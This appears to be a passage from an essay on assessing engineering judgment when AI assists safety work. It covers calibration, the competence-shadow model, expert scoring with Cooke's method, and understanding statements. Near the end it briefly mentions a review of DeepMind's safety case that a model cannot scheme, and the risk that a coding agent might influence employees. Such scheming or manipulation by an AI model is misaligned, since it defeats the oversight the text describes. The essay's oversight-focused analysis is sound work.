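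Engineers can also practice estimating probabilities. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and say how likely each answer was to be right. They then showed people how well their confidence had matched their results. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. People also improved modestly on some related tasks, but not on two others. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training made people's forecasts of world events 6 to 11 percent more accurate by a standard score. Neither study tested estimates of rare accidents, and Rae and Alexander doubt that such practice helps with those.

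### An exercise for an AI safety team

A team could combine several of these methods in an afternoon. Suppose the team is building software that silences patient-monitor alarms on a hospital ward when it classifies them as false. A facilitator has test results but doesn't show them at first.

1. **Framing.** Working silently and without AI, each person writes down what the system includes, who it could harm and what counts as a failure. The facilitator then announces that a patient has died after a year of use, and everyone writes down why. The team compares its lists.
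2. **Criteria.** Each person proposes a measure of safety. A colleague tries to describe a system that scores well on it but is still dangerous.
3. **Thresholds.** The facilitator shows the first two rows of the table below, from a test with 10,000 alarms, 200 of them real. Each person chooses a setting, gives reasons, and states how likely it is to be the safer one.
4. **Feedback.** The facilitator shows the other rows, and the team discusses who would change their mind.

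| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms silenced | 6,000 | 8,500 |
| Real alarms silenced | 2 | 10 |
| Real alarms that sound but get a late response | 16 of 198 (8%) | 4 of 190 (2%) |
| Emergencies that nurses miss or reach late | 18 | 14 |

Setting A silences fewer real alarms than B, so it looks safer to anyone who thinks of the system only as software. But it leaves 3,800 false alarms sounding, compared with 1,300 under B, and nurses tired by false alarms respond more slowly. An engineer who included the nurses in step 1 would have had a reason to ask for the missing rows in step 3.

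The answer comes within the hour, so the exercise gives the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for learning. One case can't teach much, so the team would need many different ones. A company could test the training by giving it to a random half of its new engineers and then comparing how the two halves do on a case that neither had seen.

### The competence shadow

Engineers must do the first step without AI. A language model can now draft a hazard analysis in minutes, but engineers who read the draft first may consider a narrower range of hazards. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this effect mathematically. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that engineers would have considered if they hadn't seen the AI's list.

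Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions: knowledge of how the system works, knowledge of standards, experience of how real systems fail, an understanding of the setting where the system is used, and judgment. Siddique defines judgment more narrowly than Davis does, as a sense of risk that people develop by seeing how their predictions turn out. The setting can change how serious a hazard is. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot, for example, is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia, who may not react to a warning. Siddique expects AI to do well on standards and be weaker on experience, setting and judgment.

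In the model, four mechanisms reduce a reviewer's ability to find what the AI missed:

| Mechanism | What happens to the reviewer | Ability left (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks mainly of the kinds of hazard on the AI's list | 80% |
| Attention | Spends most of the time checking the list | 30% |
| Confidence | Drops some findings because the AI didn't make them | 70% |
| Time pressure | Gets less time because the draft was so quick | 60% |

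Siddique multiplies these, which leaves about 10 percent of the reviewer's ability (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6). Suppose a person working alone would find 85 percent of the hazards and the AI finds 65 percent. The reviewer then finds only 0.10 × 0.85, or about 9 percent, of the hazards the AI missed. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or 68 percent, which is well below what the person would have found alone. Siddique calculates results for other ways of working too:

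| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI writes a draft and one person reviews it | 68% |
| AI only formats documents and checks references | 84% |
| One person works without AI | 85% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One person makes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These figures are all theoretical, because Siddique chose the inputs as plausible illustrations and nobody has measured them in safety work. The conclusions also depend on the inputs more than the paper suggests. The hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied had listed the type of failure behind only 59 percent of reported incidents. If a person working alone found 59 percent of hazards and the other inputs stayed the same, reviewing the AI's draft would raise that share to 67 percent.

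The advantage of working separately comes almost entirely from having three people. Siddique's formula gives 88 percent for three people without the AI and 84 percent for one person with it. The formula for the last method leaves out time pressure, although Siddique says time pressure applies there too. If managers allowed 85 percent of the usual time and the person found proportionally fewer hazards, the total would fall from 90 to 81 percent.

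Siddique also states that reviewing an AI's draft is as good as working alone if the AI finds at least 74 percent of the hazards, but this figure is wrong. With the same inputs, the paper's formula gives about 84 percent. A company that relied on the published figure could adopt a way of working that the model predicts would make its analysis worse.

The advice to have a person list hazards first doesn't depend on exact numbers. Following it does little harm if the shadow turns out to be weak, and the AI can still add any hazards it finds. But it saves less time, and saving time is the main reason companies want AI drafts.

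### What experiments have found

Most experiments on AI in hazard analysis have tested the quality of the AI's output. Siddique summarizes several of these. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 percent of a language model's answers. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. Qi and colleagues tested four models on a method used in chemical plants, and only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios the models produced were valid. Current models are probably much better. In any case, these results don't show whether engineers find more hazards with AI than without it.

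Studies of other kinds of work suggest that AI can help or harm performance. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond its abilities. By contrast, AI support roughly halved diagnostic errors in the clinical study that Radpour cites. Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted an AI's recommendation more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was right. A well-written hazard analysis from an AI could mislead reviewers in the same way. Training may not be enough to prevent this, since a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices rely too much on automation.

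People may also lose skills they no longer practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall that appeared within months. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

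Beginners who rely on AI may never learn the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

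The finding comes from high school mathematics, which is very different from safety engineering, but it fits Davis's account of how people learn. A junior engineer who only corrects AI drafts gets little practice at thinking of hazards that nobody has mentioned, which is the hardest part of the work. The company may not notice for years, because its senior engineers learned to do this before these tools existed.

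### Which tasks need a person's judgment

In October 2026 a framework appeared for dividing engineering work between people, AI and ordinary software. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, splits a project into small tasks and assigns each one to an arrangement. Tan tried it on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing, which had 17 tasks:

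| Arrangement | When it applies | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks what the AI produces | Engineers have a reliable automatic check | 1 |
| A statistically tested filter accepts or rejects what the AI produces | Similar tasks recur often enough to measure the error rate | 0 |
| A named person accepts or rejects the AI's draft | AI may write the draft, but nobody has an adequate automatic check | 4 |
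| AI advises and a named person does the work | AI may help but may not produce the final result | 6 |
| Engineers keep an existing software tool | AI would add nothing worthwhile | 6 |
| Engineers don't use AI | AI can't help or the organization forbids it | 0 |

Ten of the 17 tasks therefore needed a person's recorded decision. Tan requires one when nobody can turn the requirement into a check, when competent experts may disagree, or when regulations or professional responsibility require a named person. These conditions resemble Davis's description of where judgment begins. A hazard analysis would usually need such a decision because no program can check that a list of hazards is complete.

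Drawing the part was the only task with an automatic check. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the geometry, and it passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. One success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, but the arrangement relies on the checks rather than on the model. Before using the checks, Tan tested them on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs, and they gave the expected answer every time.

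The stress analysis shows how a fixed rule and a person's judgment can work together. Engineers calculate stress by dividing a part into small pieces, then repeat the calculation with smaller pieces to check whether the result stays about the same. The highest relevant stress in one part of the spar was 247 megapascals, about half the stress that would permanently deform the metal. But the calculation with larger pieces had given 183 megapascals, a change of 26 percent by Tan's measure, and the rule allowed only 5 percent. The software therefore did not pass the design and referred it to a person.

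Tan had written the rule before the run, which prevented anyone from accepting a favorable number too early. The rule made an exception for misleading stress peaks where the spar was clamped, but the troublesome peak appeared at the other end, where the load was applied. Tan left the rule unchanged and recorded this gap as a limitation. The study was a single run in which Tan both designed the process and made the human decisions, so it shows that the framework is workable but not that it makes engineering safer.

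Tan says that the framework guarantees a person's authority over a decision, not that the person decides correctly. A person who accepts or rejects an AI's draft has usually read it before forming their own view, and this arrangement has the worst results in Siddique's model. Tan allows a project to require that people form their own view before seeing the AI's. A company could make this compulsory for hazard analysis and keep both the person's list of hazards and the AI's. It would then know which hazards the person found alone, which ones the AI added, and which of the person's findings were dropped after the two lists were compared. These records would begin to supply the measurements that Siddique's model lacks.

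## How a person's or a team's judgment can be assessed

Records of which hazards an engineer found without AI would also help a company assess that engineer's judgment. A company needs a way to do this before it lets someone approve a braking system, and the public needs one before relying on the approval. Assessors can check credentials and past results, score estimates against known answers, test understanding of the system, or have outsiders review a decision.

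### Credentials and licenses

Davis describes how people come to trust experts whose work they can't check themselves. They first decide which disciplines produce reliable results. For example, most people trust mathematics professors over cab drivers on advanced mathematics, partly because professors have a better record of solving such problems. People then rely on a discipline's members to identify who among them is competent, through degrees, exams and references. A client can reasonably trust an engineer they have never met because others in the discipline have judged the engineer competent.

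Credentials are weaker evidence of good judgment in AI safety than in older fields because the discipline is so new. Machine learning researchers have a strong record of building capable models but a much shorter record of predicting what harm those models will do. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore better evidence that someone can build a model than that they can judge its risks.

Davis also looks at how well a person knows the particular case. He would trust an engineer's opinion of a bridge more if the engineer had walked across it and crawled among its girders. Similarly, someone who has ridden in the test trucks and read the incident reports is better placed to judge the trucks than someone with the same degree who has seen only a summary.

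Licensing is the most formal credential. It generally takes a four-year degree and about four years of experience, and many countries also require exams. A licensed engineer who puts a seal on a design takes legal responsibility for it. But most engineers have no license, and US states commonly exempt those who work for manufacturers. After gas explosions in Massachusetts killed one person in 2018, the NTSB urged the state to end its exemption for utility work, so that a licensed engineer would have to approve it.

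Licensing rarely applies to AI developers. No US state appears to require a license to build or approve an AI model. American licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 because few people took it. South Korea offers professional engineering qualifications in computing, and in 2024 only 3.4 percent of candidates passed the written exam for one of them. Passing a hard exam is better evidence of what someone knows than of how they will decide when their reasons conflict.

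Credentials seem better at separating experts from beginners than at ranking experts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which experienced teachers at a technical training institution estimated technical quantities significantly better than their students. But Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has spent decades scoring experts' estimates, wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

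Researchers who survey AI experts still rely on credentials. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, required participants to have at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. These requirements exclude people who know little about the subject, but they don't show that participants can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

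### Why a good outcome does not prove good judgment

An engineer's past results may not be better evidence of judgment than a degree. Davis notes that chess players and weather forecasters are fairly easy to assess because they have many clear results. Engineers who approve safety-critical systems make far fewer decisions, and most turn out well even when the engineers were careless.

Suppose half of a company's teams are careful and approve only products with a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in their first year. The other half are careless and approve products with a 5 percent chance. An outsider who knows only what happened to a team's products can work out how likely the team is to be careful:

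| What happened in the first year | Probability that the team is careful |
|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 50% |
| One product, no accident | 51% |
| 20 products, no accidents | 70% |
| One product, one accident | 17% |

One safe year is almost no evidence of good judgment, and even 20 safe products leave a lot of doubt. NASA's shuttles had returned safely from all 24 missions before Challenger's last flight. An accident is much stronger evidence of poor judgment, but about one in six teams whose first product has an accident will have been careful and unlucky.

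The Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay the Challenger launch had good reasons, and those reasons would have been just as good if the O-rings had happened to hold. But the managers who overruled them would have looked right, and might have overruled them more quickly the next time.

Assessors can avoid this problem by judging how people made a decision. They can check what the team knew, which options it considered, whether it looked for evidence against its own view, and how confident it was. They need records made before anyone knew the outcome, and ideally they shouldn't know it themselves, since a reasonable risk can look reckless after an accident. They also have to assess the reasoning itself, which the Nimrod's auditors failed to do.

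Outcomes are more useful for assessing judgment when there are many of them. A company can't wait for dozens of fatal crashes, but it can ask its engineers to predict quantities it will soon know, such as next month's test results.

### Scoring experts against known answers

Cooke's method, known as the Classical Model, turns such predictions into a score. Researchers ask experts the questions they need answered, along with test questions from the same field. The researchers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

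Experts give three values for each question. They should think there is a 5 percent chance that the true answer is below the first value, a 50 percent chance that it is below the second, and a 95 percent chance that it is below the third. The three values create four intervals. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to fall in them. Here are invented results for two experts:

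| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Expert A is overconfident, because 8 of the 20 answers fell outside A's ranges instead of the expected 2. To measure how far the results are from what was expected, researchers take each interval, multiply the observed number by the natural logarithm of observed over expected, add up the results and double the total. For A this gives:

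2 × [4 ln(4/1) + 6 ln(6/9) + 6 ln(6/9) + 4 ln(4/1)] ≈ 12.4

A calibrated expert would get a figure this high only about 0.6 percent of the time, so A's calibration score is 0.006. B's figure is 1.8, which a calibrated expert would reach or exceed 62 percent of the time, so B scores 0.62.

An expert could be well calibrated by always giving enormous ranges, which would be little help to anyone. Researchers therefore also score how informative the ranges are. Suppose the plausible answers run from 0 to 100, and A typically gives 40, 50 and 60 while B gives 20, 50 and 80. For each interval, researchers multiply its probability by the logarithm of that probability divided by the interval's share of the whole range. A's total is:

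2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1) ≈ 1.15

B's wider ranges score only 0.23. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. That product is about 0.007 for A and 0.14 for B, so B gets about 95 percent of the weight. A's ranges are narrow, but not enough to make up for how often they are wrong. Researchers also give no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff that gives the panel's combined forecast the best score. They can score that forecast as if it came from one more expert, so the method assesses teams as well as individuals.

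How researchers combine experts' answers also matters. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

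### Whether the scores predict anything

Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions from their own fields, all with known answers. About three quarters of them were so poorly calibrated that a calibrated person would do as badly by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

Luck alone doesn't seem to explain the differences between experts. The researchers shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see how much experts would differ by chance. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimated that the experts might be equally good, or equally bad, in about a fifth of the panels.

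They then set the weights using 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest, to see whether the weights work on new questions. Weighting by performance beat weighting everyone equally in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but did better overall because they were considerably more informative. That trade-off may be good for estimating food poisoning cases, but it is less attractive for a safety engineer, who may care most about the extreme value that a narrower range leaves out.

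Earlier tests had given mixed results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes a test by Robert Clemen in which performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These researchers had removed one question at a time and used the rest to predict it. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in predicting that question.

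Much of the benefit may come from asking experts for ranges. For single-number predictions, the typical error from averaging the experts' middle values was 1.46 times the error from combining their full ranges with equal weights. It was 1.65 times the error with performance weights, but that figure probably overstates the advantage of those weights because the researchers tested them on the same questions they had used to set them. A company without time to score its experts could still gain a lot by asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that averaging single guesses may not help when a few of them are wildly wrong.

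Cooke helped write all these favorable studies, and they mostly judge the winner by the same score his method uses to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* makes this criticism of his early tests. Testing on new questions partly addresses this problem, but the evidence would be more convincing if performance weights also won on a measure chosen by Cooke's critics.

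The choice of questions strongly affects how well experts appear to perform. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined where the true answers fell within 20 experts' ranges in a study of ice sheets. Differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation and differences between experts less than 2 percent, and some questions surprised nearly everyone. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that with few questions the method can detect only large differences in skill. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten questions, and each extra one takes up experts' time.

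Cooke's formula can also misjudge calibrated experts when questions are related. If several questions are about crashes in one city that had an unusually icy winter, a calibrated expert might get them all wrong for that one reason, but the formula would count them as separate mistakes. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that in simulations with related questions, the usual test could reject up to 68 percent of calibrated experts when it should reject 5 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

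Calleo's simplest correction is to scale the result down in proportion to the effective number of questions. If the effective number for expert A's 20 questions were only 12, the figure of 12.4 would fall to about 7.5, and A's calibration score would rise from 0.006 to 0.06. A would still look overconfident, but the evidence would be much weaker.

### Scoring experts on AI risk

Governments and researchers have used Cooke's method on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Studies of AI risk usually collect estimates in simpler ways. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave their best guesses, ranges and reasons in two rounds. One model of a ransomware attack alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds simple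 calibration exercises, which may make experts more careful. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to language models' answers, but no published study seems to use them to weight human experts on AI risk.

One reason may be that good test questions are hard to find. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate on. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) finds little empirical evidence on which to base a probability of catastrophe.

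The method is easier to use for more routine judgments. Before each software release, a robotaxi company could have its engineers predict how often the cars will brake needlessly or get stranded, then score the predictions a few weeks later. Anthropic could have asked the 16 employees it surveyed to predict how a new model would do on specific research tasks, then tested the model. Poor scores would have been a reason to rely less on the employees' answers about replacing a researcher, though good scores wouldn't have proved those answers right.

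### Testing whether people understand a decision

A person can make good predictions about braking and still not understand the safety case they are about to approve. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) argues that this danger is growing because engineers work under time pressure and can use AI to write convincing safety documents. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but an AI-written one may be coherent even if nobody at the company could have written it. People also tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it step by step.

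Bloomfield borrows an account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For Elgin, someone who understands a subject can use what they know to reason and act, not just repeat it. Understanding also relies on simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the purpose. One example is the assumption that a truck brakes at a steady rate. It's good enough for roughly estimating the stopping distance on a dry road, but an engineer who understands it knows not to rely on it for an icy bend.

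Bloomfield proposes two documents, one of which is the Understanding Basis. It extends a safety case, built with Assurance 2.0, to argue that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. The people who write it check whether the argument is consistent, whether it rests on real evidence, and whether its simplifications are true enough. They also compare it with what people outside the project know, and explain any disagreement.

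The person who makes the decision then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which claims that they understand enough to make it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked out what this statement should cover. For the invented hospital that wants to use software to find bleeding in head scans, its director would have to understand four things:

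| What the director must understand | A question the director should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| The safety justification | Why do the test results support the limit of 1 missed and delayed bleed in 1,000? |
| The system in its setting | How do the software, the scanners and the night staff affect one another? |
| The decision | Who would be harmed if it were wrong, and could the hospital reverse it? |
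| The choice of frame | Why is the hospital considering this software instead of a second night radiologist? |

The director could answer the first three questions perfectly and still be solving the wrong problem, so Barrett and colleagues treat the choice of frame as a condition for the rest.

For each of the four, the director has to show that they can reason from the evidence to the claims, explain the argument in their own words, predict what would happen if something changed, find reasons to doubt the argument, and revise it when it no longer supports the decision. An assessor might have them defend the case without AI, or give them a plausible AI-written argument with a hidden flaw.

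Some of these tests could have definite answers. In the hospital's original system, a quarter of bleeds arrived at night and the overall risk was about 1.3 in 1,000. An assessor could ask the director what would happen to the risk if half of bleeds arrived at night. It would nearly double, to about 2.5 in 1,000. A director who expected little change wouldn't have understood that the night shift was the problem.

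Nobody can understand every detail of a complex system, so the director may rely on colleagues but has to say where and why. In the statement, the director also lists what they don't understand and says whether the decision depends on it. The decision probably doesn't depend on how the hospital's scheduling software sorts its files, but it does depend on whether the scans used in testing resemble those of future patients. A director who didn't know that would have to find out, justify relying on someone who knows, or put off the decision.

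Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company that makes robots and wants an AI agent to write its code. They played both the safety experts and the decision-maker. They couldn't make a convincing case for using the agent throughout the company, so they limited its use to product development and added safeguards. They eventually changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. They also compared their case with guidance on human insiders and found a danger they had missed, that the AI might influence employees.

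Writing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case. But the trial doesn't show that the method can be used to identify who understands a system, because the team members had designed the tests but not yet taken them. Some of the people who ran the trial had also developed the method.

Even a well-tested assessment could misjudge people. An experienced operator may notice that a machine sounds wrong but be unable to explain why, while a fluent manager may explain the safety case well and still approve a dangerous system to meet a deadline. Prediction and challenge tests would probably be fairer to the operator than an explanation test. A chief executive may also rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers, and it isn't yet clear how the chief executive could show that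 this trust was justified.

### Having outsiders review a decision

Outside reviewers can assess a decision without knowing much about the people who made it, but they need a process that keeps them from simply adopting the developer's view. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports on a review of a published Google DeepMind safety case and recommends how others should conduct such reviews.

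Most importantly, reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could cause harm and how strict the safety work needs to be, then compare their answers with the developer's. They may also want to estimate the residual risk and pick out the weakest parts of the argument before they see the developer's assessment of either. Within the team, each person should make their own assessment before the group discusses it, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence everyone else.

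Suppose three reviewers privately write down the chance of a severe failure as 1, 4 and 10 percent. They then read the developer's estimate of 0.1 percent, and all three lower theirs to about 0.5 percent. The developer may have shown them good evidence, or they may simply have moved toward its number. Because their first estimates are on record, someone can ask each reviewer what changed their mind. If they had recorded only their final estimates, their agreement would have looked like independent support.

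Before judging the argument, reviewers should find out which decision the safety case is meant to support, what system it covers, where people will use the system, and how long the case remains valid. Developers keep making their models more capable, so a claim that a model can't do something dangerous may soon be out of date. Reviewers should then look for objections to every step and argue as strongly as they can that the case is inadequate. Two people in the group also tried weighing how strongly each piece of evidence supported a claim. They found that the exercise helped them think, but they got little direct use from the results.

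Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the review, or roughly four person-months, for a single round of comments. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and had to reconstruct some material that a cooperative developer could have given them. With closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. METR's reviewers had much more access to Anthropic's internal evidence. The group recommends that developers who can't publish sensitive evidence show it to trusted reviewers under restrictions.

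An outside review mainly assesses the reasoning behind one decision, which may not reflect the team's general judgment. A team with good judgment may write a poor safety case in a hurry, and a weak team may hire someone to write a good one. The reviewers' judgment also needs checking. If reviewers keep a record of their initial doubts and estimates, a company or regulator can compare it with what later goes wrong and learn, over several reviews, which reviewers tend to find real problems.
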